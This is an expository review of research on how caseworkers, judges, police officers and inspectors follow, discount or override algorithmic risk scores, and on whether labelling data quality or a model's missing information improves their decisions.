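Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker argued that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one team member uncomfortable, so they alerted the colleagues handling that case and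 proposed combining the two reports.

In Douglas County, a regression found no association between scores and decisions (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04), but the estimate is uncertain enough that a child who scores 15 could have almost twice the odds of an investigation of a child who scores 5. Scores and decisions can also be associated even if nobody looks at the scores, because both depend on a family's history. In Allegheny they were strongly associated before the tool existed. The lack of an association in Douglas County suggests that its teams weighed quite different facts from those the model used, or that the sample was too small to show an overlap.

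The recordings come from one county soon after the tool's launch, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them. The county has since updated the tool. But the transcripts capture real deliberations, which interviews cannot, and the complaints about history and context resemble what staff elsewhere have told researchers.

### Context the tools leave out

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) quotes an Allegheny hotline worker who objected to the weight of an old criminal record, saying that somebody who was in prison ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The worker disputed the record's relevance rather than its accuracy, and that kind of objection is harder to check than a wrong date. An old conviction may still help predict outcomes across thousands of families, even if it is irrelevant to the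 family on the phone. And if the model already gives old convictions little weight, a worker who discounts the score because of one is correcting for something the model has already taken into account.

A different tool in Wisconsin caused more practical trouble. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years with a child-welfare agency, observing 80 team meetings and interviewing 20 staff. Caseworkers had to complete a 104-item assessment of each child, and an algorithm used the answers to recommend a level of foster care and set the foster parents' pay. Four in five of those interviewed said the tool had harmed their work because it did not account for trauma.

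The same proportion described a problem with placements. The rules required staff to use the recommended level of care, but children were more likely to settle when they lived with relatives. The algorithm also did not account for the shortage of foster homes, so it could recommend a placement that did not exist. The caseworkers could see that the recommendation was useless, but they were not free to depart from it. They had to do extra work to fix the resulting problems while following the rules.

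These caseworkers did not object to tools in general. They valued a simpler one that organised the team's own discussion of a child's trauma, although the agency had to invest heavily in making it work. In an earlier eight-month study of the same child-welfare system, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) similarly concluded that both caseworkers and managers need to trust the outcome that a tool aims at before they will support it. The two studies share authors and a setting, so neither independently confirms the other. Eiermann and colleagues also found no resistance on principle in Douglas County.

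### Sound discounting or self-justification

Caseworkers who explain away a score may be using information that the model lacks, or they may be defending a decision they have already made. The Douglas County transcripts contain evidence of both.

Some of the reasons were good. Caseworkers had learned in training that the score left out the current report and did not require any particular action. If a family already has a social worker, state rules allow that worker to deal with a new concern, so closing the new report is reasonable even when the risk is high. Caseworkers also remarked that a score of 1 was probably so low because the family had no history, which is how an official should treat a score based on an almost empty file.

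Other features look more like self-justification. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team criticise a score that agreed with its decision. Yet if a model relies too heavily on history, a 19 that agrees with the team's decision is as doubtful as one that doesn't. Caseworkers also expected parents' criminal records to push the score up, but the Douglas County model didn't include those records, so they can't be the reason for a high score. The teams saw the records separately and seem to have assumed that the model included them.

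Looking at the score last probably made this worse. It keeps the score from influencing a team's judgement, but by then the team has a decision to defend and several more families to discuss. Teams spent about 12 minutes on the average referral, and reopening one takes time from the next.

Judging whether discounting helps children requires knowing what happened to them afterwards. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 observations at another child protection agency. For randomly chosen families, teams could consult a similar score based on child-welfare records that they could already look up. They consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions about these families. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in these families than in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

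The teams achieved this without following the score mechanically. Their investigations shifted towards children who were more likely to come to harm, but they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Meeting notes suggest that the score led the teams to consider things it did not measure, such as changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, though this depends on modelling, because the agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide.

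The trial shows that officials can discount scores and still make good use of them. It does not settle whether Douglas County's teams did so, or what happens when the data behind a score are wrong, since the researchers introduced no errors. In explaining the results, Grimon and Mills mention that workers had their own information and understood what went into the algorithm.

Douglas County's teams lacked that clarity. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the score used, and they made a game of guessing the next score. Saxena and Guha report that interviews with Allegheny's hotline workers found something similar. The county had told workers very little about how the tool worked, and they considered it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly. They too played a guessing game, in their case to learn more about the tool.

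Overrides are also hard to judge by their effect on racial disparities. In the extended Allegheny study, workers with the tool investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls. If the displayed scores alone had decided, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. Workers' judgement therefore narrowed the gap from 15 points to 9, which was also the gap before the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse (2026), however, finds that the tool reduced racial disparities in both screening and removals from home. Neither result shows whether a worker who closed a particular call had a good reason. She might have known that an entry was out of date, or she might have guessed wrongly about what was in the score and happened to be right about the family.

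## What happens when officials are told how good the data are

Workers on Allegheny's hotline could open the records behind a score, but nobody told them which scores were based on poor data. An agency could show this on the screen to encourage calibrated trust, where a worker follows the score closely when the data are good and gives it less weight when they are poor. To do this, she would need to know how far to adjust a doubtful score and in which direction.

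### How much to discount a doubtful score

Call the score that a family would get from a correct and complete file its real score. Suppose that errors in the files are random, so they raise scores as often as they lower them and have nothing to do with how high the real score is. The average score is 10, and the screen shows 18 for one family. Some families shown at 18 belong there. Others are there because an error pushed them up, and these outnumber the ones that an error pushed down, because far more families have real scores below 18 than above it. The real scores of families shown at 18 therefore average less than 18. The best straight-line estimate is

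real score ≈ m + r × (s − m)

where m is the average score, s is the shown score, and r is the share of the variation in shown scores that is real. Statisticians measure variation by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If the shown scores have a variance of 30 and real differences between families account for 24 of it, r is 24/30 = 0.8 and the estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 16.4. If real differences account for only 12, r is 0.4 and the estimate drops to 13.2. Low scores move up in the same way, so with an r of 0.4 a shown score of 3 becomes 7.2.

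An agency could estimate r by correcting a sample of files and recalculating their scores. It would need a separate estimate for each group of families, perhaps 0.8 for those who have lived in the county for years and 0.4 for recent arrivals. Using a single value for everyone would pull all the scores towards 10 but leave the families in the same order, so the worker would still not know which scores to doubt.

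This correction fails when records are missing. Suppose that each missing entry can only lower a score, as when a query returns zero for a family with three earlier reports. A family shown at 18 then has a real score of 18 or more, so a worker who discounts it to 13.2 moves the estimate the wrong way and might close a call that she should have investigated. She should add points instead, and how many depends on how much is missing. The formula does raise low scores, but a family with a real score of 15 and an almost empty file might show a 3, and raising that to 7.2 would still make the family look fairly safe.

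In practice, data errors can make some scores too low and others too high. During the Allegheny glitch, scores that were too low outnumbered those that were too high by about two to one, so neither raising nor lowering every score would have suited every family. A label reading "low data quality" would have left workers to guess whether a score was too low or too high, and many people would probably take it as a reason to worry less about a high score.

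### Labels on the data

A data quality tag is a label beside the data that tells the user how reliable they are. Researchers have been testing these tags since the 1990s, mostly with business managers in mind. Companies were pooling their data in large warehouses, where managers used figures from departments they knew little about. Fisher, Chengalur-Smith and Ballou (2003), in *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality*, noted that tags would generally be expensive to produce and maintain, so they are worth having only if they change people's decisions.

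In each experiment, participants choose from a list of options, such as flats to rent, each described by attributes like rent and commuting time. Some participants also see a tag showing how reliable the data for each attribute are. The researchers arrange the data so that one option looks best unless participants consider that an attribute in its favour is unreliable. If the group with tags has a different favourite from the group without them, the researchers conclude that the tags affected the choice.

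Early results were mixed. Tags sometimes changed choices in a 1999 experiment by Chengalur-Smith and colleagues and in the 2003 experiment, both of which used paper materials and fewer than ten options. *The Impact of Data Quality Tagging on Decision Outcomes* (Shanks, 2001) found that tags changed choices when people used "elimination by attributes" but not when they used an additive strategy. In elimination, a person ranks the flats by the most important attribute and uses the others only to break ties. The additive strategy gives each flat points for every attribute, and the highest total wins. When Shanks and Tansley gave people a database of 100 options in 2002, tags changed the favourite in only one of four comparisons, which involved a very simple task with four attributes.

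The early experiments agree more about the effect of experience. Fisher and colleagues found that people used the tags more as they progressed from novice to professional. The other experiments also suggest that inexperienced people and people with complex tasks use them less, probably because they already have enough to take in. Fisher and colleagues recommended tags for managers who lack experience of the particular field, which makes sense because a hotline worker with fifteen years in the county may already know which database is patchy.

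In *The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process*, Price and Shanks (2011) tried to make tags more useful by first interviewing nine people at work about what kind would help them. The interviewees preferred a traffic light labelled "accuracy", with an explanation of what it meant and how it was worked out. One said she would not trust a tag without that explanation. Price and Shanks then asked 62 postgraduates to choose from 100 flats. The groups with tags saw a red light on commuting time.

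The favourite flat was the same with and without tags, under both strategies. The only significant change was that participants using the additive strategy took about 50% longer when they had tags. Almost all the participants with tags understood them, but only two of the 33 ignored commuting time because of its poor quality. The others said commuting time mattered too much to leave out, that they could check it when they visited the flat, or that the figure was probably not far off. One pointed out it was the only information available.

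To see where the extra time went, Price and Shanks asked another 13 people to think aloud while choosing. People with tags spent 29% of their time working out what the task was and which attributes to use, compared with 16% for people without tags. They kept returning to this question after they had started looking at flats. Two of them repeatedly said they should not use commuting time, and then used it. The tags gave people more to think about, but most of them made the same choice they would have made without tags.

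However, "no change in choice" slightly overstates the result of the main experiment. Under the additive strategy, 12 of 15 people without tags chose the favourite flat, but only 8 of 16 people with tags did. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from nothing to a drop of about 60 percentage points. The tags may have changed people's choices by scattering them without producing a new favourite, though it isn't clear that this was an improvement.

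A worker with a risk score is in a similar position to the people using the additive strategy. The score is a total, and she can't see how it would change if she left out a doubtful input. A person choosing a flat could at least untick commuting time and sort the list again, but most risk tools don't let the worker recalculate the score without a particular input.

The tags in these experiments also applied to a whole column of data. A red light on commuting time was the same for all 100 flats, so no one could tell from it which flats had the wrong figure. On the hotline, a tag like this might show that criminal records are often out of date. Developers can use that to give those records less weight in the model, but the worker needs to know whether the record of the man in the household being assessed is out of date.

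### Showing people the training data

The data used to build a model can also cause it to give poor advice, so some researchers have shown users a description of the training data. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, one participant said that a larger pool of data would make them more confident. Others wanted to see where their own case fell within the data. This is more helpful for calibrating trust, because the training data may cover a million families but include hardly any like the one being assessed.

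In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) tested such displays on healthcare workers, using a model that predicts diabetes. They chose training data with known faults, including an implausible number of zeros. One group saw information about the data, such as the spread of each measurement, its extreme values and an overall quality rating. Another saw which factors the model relied on, and a third saw both. All three groups could remove doubtful data and retrain the model, and had 15 minutes to make it as accurate as possible.

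The 18 people who saw everything produced significantly more accurate models than the other groups, although they found the task more demanding. But the 70 participants' ratings of their trust in the system hardly differed between the three displays (p = 0.85). Every group saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the displays raised trust in general.

In separate interviews with 30 other healthcare workers, many said that seeing the problems in the data increased their trust. One trusted the system more because the extreme values had gone "after I have removed them". Another looked at the zeros and began to suspect that "maybe it's not the patients" and that something was wrong with the system. That suspicion would have been useful in Allegheny, where false zeros went into live scores. The first worker's trust may also be justified, but deleting odd values doesn't guarantee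 that a model is right about the next patient, and a hotline worker cannot retrain the county's model.

A questionnaire about trust measures how much people trust advice, not whether their trust is well placed. To measure that, researchers have to give people both good and bad advice and see whether they follow the good advice more than the bad, which Bhattacharya and colleagues did not do.

Zanwar (2023), in *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process*, tested something similar in a small online experiment. The 61 participants, about three-quarters of them medical students or professionals, used an algorithm's estimates to help them judge the chance that each of 15 skin lesions was a melanoma. Half of the participants were told how the algorithm had been trained and tested and how often it was wrong. For about half, three of the algorithm's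 15 estimates were noticeably wrong.

Learning about the training and the error rate had no significant effect on people's confidence in the algorithm or on how far their estimates differed from its own. The wrong estimates did increase that difference, from an average of 14 percentage points when the algorithm made no errors to 20 when it made the three errors, although people's stated confidence in it was about the same. Over 15 cases, people would produce this six-point gap if they departed from each of the three wrong estimates by about 30 points more than usual and treated the rest as usual. That would be well-placed distrust, but the averages don't show whether it happened.

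*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that stated trust is a rough guide to behaviour. People who reported more trust in an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. People who consulted the evidence behind the advice tended to report less trust. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An agency that judged a data quality display by whether staff reported more trust might therefore reject a display that led staff to check the evidence.

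### Telling people what the model lacks

Even good data leave out some facts that matter, and workers are often unsure which ones. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, tested whether it helps to tell people which facts are missing. They asked 664 people, recruited through a crowdwork site and social media, to predict the sale prices of houses with a model's help. Participants saw eight features of each house. The model used all but three of them: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish.

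Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each guess, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback. One group heard nothing about the missing features. A second group got a single message at the start, listing the three features the model lacked. A third group got this message and, for every house, a reminder with the three features highlighted.

The reminders changed how people made their predictions. Participants who had spent a lot of time looking at homes online tended to put less weight on the model. One decided that the model was no help because it was "missing information". With reminders, experienced participants more often started from the model's price and adjusted it for the bathrooms and finish, as the researchers had hoped. Less experienced participants also used the rating of materials and finish more when they had reminders.

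But neither kind of prompt made predictions significantly more accurate. People without any prompt already came about $17,500 closer to the true price than the model did, so they had evidently worked out that bathrooms and finish mattered. They had only eight features to consider and twelve chances to learn from their mistakes. Holstein and colleagues suggest that prompts could help more where there are hundreds of features and little feedback, as in child welfare, but their experiment did not test this.

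People with less experience did slightly worse if they got only the message at the start. Holstein and colleagues think the message may have put them off the model in general without showing them how to correct it, which would be a form of algorithm aversion. The increase in error was small, only just statistically significant, and one of several comparisons, so it could be due to chance. It is still a reason for caution, because a one-off message, perhaps a slide in a training session, is the cheapest thing for an agency to provide. The people who also had reminders with each house did not do worse.

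Telling people what a model lacks can also lead them to count the same information twice. The type of heating predicts a house's price quite well by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, because other features, such as the year of construction, can provide much of the same information. A person who knows that the model lacks heating might still adjust the price for it. Holstein and colleagues did not find this double counting in their experiment, perhaps because most of the practice houses had the same heating. On the hotline, a caller might mention that the father has lost his job. The model has no entry for employment, but it may include the benefit claim that followed, so a worker who adds a few points for the lost job may be counting it twice. To warn her, the agency would need to know how far unrecorded facts overlap with recorded ones,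 which is hard to find out without data on the unrecorded facts.

### General warnings and specific ones

A simpler approach is to tell people that the system makes mistakes and ask them to check. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they picked five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated all ten. The researchers had planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' pages.

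Some participants got only basic instructions. Others also got a warning that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A third group heard instead that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it. One version of the dashboard showed a single percentage for each applicant, and the other showed separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

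The warning led to more checking by some measures. For the first job, warned participants opened about 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 for those given basic instructions. But they did not choose better applicants. On average, every group picked just over four of the five right people for each job. Warned participants rated their own decisions more highly, partly because the questions asked whether they had considered all the information. Telling participants about their responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices. Participants who saw a single percentage spent less time on the opening page than those who saw three ratings, but they chose equally well.

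The abstract recommends warnings and less condensed data as ways to improve decisions, which goes further than these results support. Participants who looked at more detail did choose better applicants, but that may be because careful people do both. The task was also fairly easy, which left little room for a warning to help. The fairest reading is that a warning can get people to open more pages, which helps only if those pages contain the error and people recognise it. For example, someone who didn't know what a Magister was could have read the page and still missed the error.

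Research on chatbots and other AI advisers that state false facts has similar findings. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on whether users doubt an answer, check it and rely on it. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard message that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In another experiment, they helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. Citing sources also tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because it makes checking easier.

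Blanchard and colleagues add that most of these experiments measured only reliance. When people follow a wrong answer after a warning, it is often unclear whether they never doubted it, doubted it but did not check, or checked and missed the error. The remedy would differ in each case. A better label might help an official who never doubts a score, but one who doubts it and has no way to check needs access to the records.

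People might also learn how reliable a system is by using it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an AI adviser, and could then change their answers. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the advisers that were right far more often than those that were wrong (67% against 21% of the time). Without this feedback, the wrong advisers persuaded people 48% of the time, and the right ones did no better, at 38%.

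Jones and colleagues found that conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. A risk score comes without any argument, so those percentages would not apply to a hotline, but the need for feedback probably does. A hotline worker who closes a call may never hear what happened to the child. If she sends an investigator, the result may come weeks later and go to a different team. She could use a score for years without finding out that it is unreliable for families who have just moved to the county.

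### From students and crowdworkers to officials

Almost none of the participants in these experiments were officials, who might use tags more or less than the participants did. Students choosing an imaginary flat lose nothing by trusting a bad figure, and Price and Shanks suggest that people might take tags more seriously in an emergency room, where a mistake is serious and soon obvious. Officials also have experience, and Fisher and colleagues found that professionals used tags more than novices did. But officials have less time, and an extra minute spent puzzling over each tag adds up over a day of referrals. They may also ignore tags, as Douglas County's teams seem to have ignored the removal percentages on their screens.

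Officials also work under rules that the experiments left out. A student who distrusts a dashboard can pick another applicant, but the Wisconsin caseworkers had to use recommendations they already distrusted. Labeling the data as poor would therefore not have given them more decision autonomy.

Studies of quite different tasks, with medical students as well as crowdworkers, found that general statements about data quality do little to improve decisions, so this finding seems the most likely to carry over to officials. The exact effect sizes are much less likely to carry over. There is also some evidence that officials can use specific knowledge about data without any label. Caseworkers in Douglas County, for example, attributed a very low score to an almost empty file.

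Nobody seems to have published a direct test in which officials decide real cases with and without information about the quality of the data. A useful trial would attach a specific note to some scores, such as "The county has no records for this family before March, so the score may be too low", and compare decisions on families with poor data and families with good data. If the note worked, workers would depart from the score more often, and in the right direction, where the data were poor, but no more often than before where the data were good. If they departed from it more often in both groups, the note would only have made them more suspicious. A county that can recalculate its scores from corrected files, as the researchers did in Allegheny, already has much of what such a trial needs.

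## Other reasons why officials follow or reject advice

Labels and warnings about data can work only if officials rely more on advice they believe is good. But officials also respond to who seems to be giving the advice, whom it concerns and whether they already agreed with it, and these factors can matter more than the quality of the advice.

### How much the score itself matters

The most direct way to test a score's influence is to change it and leave the rest of the file alone. Deliberately giving some people a worse score would be unethical, so Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, used two models that were about equally accurate but often disagreed. They trained both models on the same features but with slightly different historical data. During the 2021–22 admissions cycle, officers at a selective American university saw 19,545 applications,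 each with a score from 1 to 10 from a randomly chosen one of the two models.

The two models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. Yet showing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

This is partly good news, since changing the training data altered the scores but changed the decisions little. But officers who ignore an arbitrary difference between scores might also ignore a well-founded one, and the experiment couldn't show whether they would because there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university meant the score mainly to help them decide which files needed attention. A hotline worker handling a short phone call has much less information to weigh against a score.

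Officials can also agree with advice without relying on it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, followed its recommendations 70% of the time. A judge who never saw the assessment might agree with it just as often. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which showing judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions.

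That trial may understate how much judges would rely on the score if a court used it every day. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that it involved a single judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score that is missing from half the cases, then start using it once every file has one. Reliance measured in an experiment therefore depends partly on the experiment's design, which is a reason not to compare percentages from different studies too closely.

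### Advice from a computer and advice from a person

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether officials defer to a score because it comes from a computer. In the first of their three experiments in the Netherlands, 605 participants made a decision about teachers with the help of a prediction of the teachers' performance, which other evidence contradicted. Participants who were told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who were told it came from a human expert. A second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result.

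Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no evidence of automation bias. Their test is narrower than the term suggests, because it compares how people respond to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. If participants deferred too easily to both, the comparison would show no difference. The result therefore suggests that people don't defer to a prediction merely because a computer made it, but it doesn't show that they will resist a wrong one.

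*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with 1,019 Americans who had worked in policing or law. About 42% were lawyers or law students, and fewer than 3% were judges. Participants read short profiles of real defendants and estimated the chance that each would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The second estimate was the same for everyone, but some were told it came from an algorithm, some from an experienced judge, and some from a survey of 286 people.

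The researchers measured reliance as the share of the distance that a participant moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and ends at 48% has moved 8 of the 20 points toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.4. The weight was below one half in 79% of cases, so participants mostly trusted themselves. They gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's. On a simpler measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, the algorithm's lead over the judge was about one point and not statistically significant.

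Participants' comments about the algorithm were a poor guide to how they used it. One distrusted it because "I have no idea what it's calculating", yet gave it 4.5% more weight than other sources of advice. Another wrote that "Algorithms are good" but gave it no weight at all. The comparison is loose, because these are individual cases and the researchers gauged stated trust from written comments, but it fits the earlier evidence that stated trust is a rough guide to behaviour.

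The preference for algorithms also depended on the task. In a second experiment, participants decided whether to issue a search warrant after a source had identified a suspect with 75% confidence. Facial recognition persuaded them about as well as an eyewitness and slightly better than an anonymous informant. (The paper's introduction puts facial recognition ahead of eyewitnesses, but its results show no significant difference.) In a third experiment, participants sentenced a drug offender after receiving a recommendation of two years, well below the guideline range of 5 to 15 years. They stayed closer to this recommendation when it came from a probation officer than from an algorithm or a judge.

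The descriptions of the sources may explain some of this. In the first experiment, participants learned that the algorithm used thousands of past defendant records, which is a reason to trust it. Nobody told them whether those records were accurate, and few people would think to ask.

### Stereotypes and the childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. Because the prejudice was in how people used the advice, it could affect decisions even if the predictions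 were fair.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They too showed no automation bias, but they showed no selective adherence either.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the experiment taking place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded their benefits back. A risk model that treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk had helped to choose which claims to check. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. They argue that civil servants who had just lived through this were alert to discrimination by algorithms and by themselves.

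That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the third experiment differed from the second in both its date and the kind of participant. Civil servants may be less inclined than other people to follow stereotypes at any time, perhaps because their training and the rules of their job discourage it. They may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and been more careful than they would be at work. The effect in the second experiment may also have been partly due to chance. A shortage of participants is a less likely reason, since the third experiment was the largest. Repeating it with civil servants in a country that had no such scandal, or with Dutch civil servants some years later, would help separate these explanations.

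Evidence from real courts suggests that professional training is not enough to stop race from influencing whether officials follow advice. Kentucky introduced bail recommendations based on risk scores. Albright's study, summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that judges were more likely to replace these recommendations with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that race, age, employment and marital status were among the factors that predicted when judges would depart from sentencing advice. *Man and machine* notes that Black offenders tended to get longer sentences, which may reflect the judges' own bias.

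Defendants who look comparable in the records may differ in ways that a judge could see in court, so these studies can't prove prejudice in any one case. But the Virginia judges were also lenient to young defendants with high scores, probably because they thought youth was a reason for mercy. Better data would not have changed their minds, because they were weighing something besides risk.

### Advice that officers already agreed with

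An official's expectations need not involve a stereotype. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment in which 124 Dutch police officers read up to three scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, officers had to help close off the area by going to one of two places on a map. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two places.

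The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place most would choose. For the cash machine robbery, this was the place near the highway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended this place or the other one, and whether it gave a reason, such as "suspects of robberies often flee via the highway".

Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7:

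| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Trust was about 0.38 points higher when the advice matched officers' judgement. Explanations had no significant effect, although officers noticed that the explained advice was more detailed. The margin of error allows for a small effect in either direction.

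In the table, officers trusted advice more when it confirmed what they already thought, but even advice that contradicted them scored above the midpoint of 4. This is milder than Selten and colleagues' conclusion that officers trust only advice that confirms their views. The largest gap in trust was between the two groups that received no explanations, and these groups happened to differ in how much they trusted technology in general. The researchers think this difference was too small to matter much, but it could account for part of the gap.

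More trust made officers only slightly more likely to follow the advice. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds by about 1.3, so 0.38 points would raise them by roughly 10%. Agreement may matter more than this suggests, because an officer who expects the robbers to take the highway will probably go there whatever the system recommends.

Trusting surprising advice less can also be quite reasonable. Suppose an officer is 90% sure that the robbers took the highway, and the system picks the right place 80% of the time. If the system also recommends the highway, the chance that it is right is

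(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 97%

If it recommends the other place, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

The officer should therefore trust the system much more when it agrees with her, if her 90% confidence is justified. Selten and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, but their scenarios had no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether the officers' confidence was justified. Without correct answers, the experiment also can't show that officers would correct a faulty recommendation, only that they doubt an unexpected one.

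### Inspectors who preferred their own lists

Restaurant inspections allow a better test because the inspector finds out what is in the kitchen. In early 2016 a large American city tried two algorithms for choosing which restaurants to visit. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a 2022 working paper by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, describes the pilot in detail.

Inspectors first ranked the restaurants in their area in the order they meant to visit them. A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and a more complex one added information from the review site Yelp. The city combined the top choices from all three rankings into one randomly ordered list and asked inspectors to work down it. The city told them that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but did not mention algorithms.

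Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, compared with 27% of those that only the complex algorithm had ranked there and 29% of those that only the simple one had. The city gave each violation between 1 and 5 points for severity. Restaurants that only the inspectors had chosen averaged 6.8 points, but the algorithms' choices averaged about five points more, roughly one extra serious violation, such as poor refrigeration. The simple algorithm did about as well as the complex one, although the pilot was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

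The inspectors' most common explanation was that the algorithms ignored travelling distance. Yet they often passed over a closer restaurant that an algorithm had recommended. They were also not significantly better at reaching restaurants that were overdue for a visit or had more serious violations. The inspectors seem to have followed rules of thumb, such as that older restaurants are dirtier. The restaurants they chose themselves had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for those the algorithms chose. Algorithm aversion is an unlikely reason because nobody had told the inspectors that an algorithm was involved.

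The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), is slightly less critical of the inspectors. It acknowledges that they departed from the lists partly to serve the department's other aims, but still finds that these departures did not improve outcomes.

Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and nobody knows how clean the others were. If inspectors skipped the algorithms' weaker suggestions, the algorithms would look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had favored higher-ranked restaurants, but inspectors could have used clues that the rankings missed. A long record of violations may also partly reflect a strict inspector. A city that relied on such records for years could keep sending inspectors back to restaurants that had merely had a tough inspection.

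Managers assigned cases better than an algorithm did at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts a list of cases from either their managers or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower for analysts with the algorithm's lists. Managers had been using their discretion to match cases and analysts, and they probably had information about both that the algorithm lacked. The algorithm replaced the managers' decisions rather than advising them, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have used a suggested list. The researchers also randomly assigned suggested completion dates, which raised the share of cases finished on time by about 4 percentage points.

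The child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills is a closer comparison with the restaurant inspections, because staff there were also free to ignore the advice. They used it well, and the gains came mainly from complicated reports, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty. Their meetings may have helped, because about five people discussed each family and looked up different sources, whereas an inspector chose the next restaurant alone. The teams also had the new report about the child, which the score left out, while the inspectors' beliefs about old or cheap restaurants added little to the record of what earlier inspectors had found.

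### Which data errors officials catch

Suppose the hotline's database wrongly lists a violent conviction for two fathers, and both families get a score of 18. In the first case, the caller is a teacher who describes a calm home and a single missed lunch. The score seems absurd to the worker, so she asks her supervisor to let her close the call. In the second case, the family lives on a street the worker associates with trouble. She expected such a score, and she sends an investigator without opening the file.

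She made the right decision about the first father, but she didn't discover the false conviction. She rejected the score because it looked wrong to her, and would have done so even if the conviction had been real. An official who accepts only advice she already agrees with will catch some data errors by luck and miss those that match her expectations. In Douglas County, too, teams found fault only with scores that differed from their own judgment.

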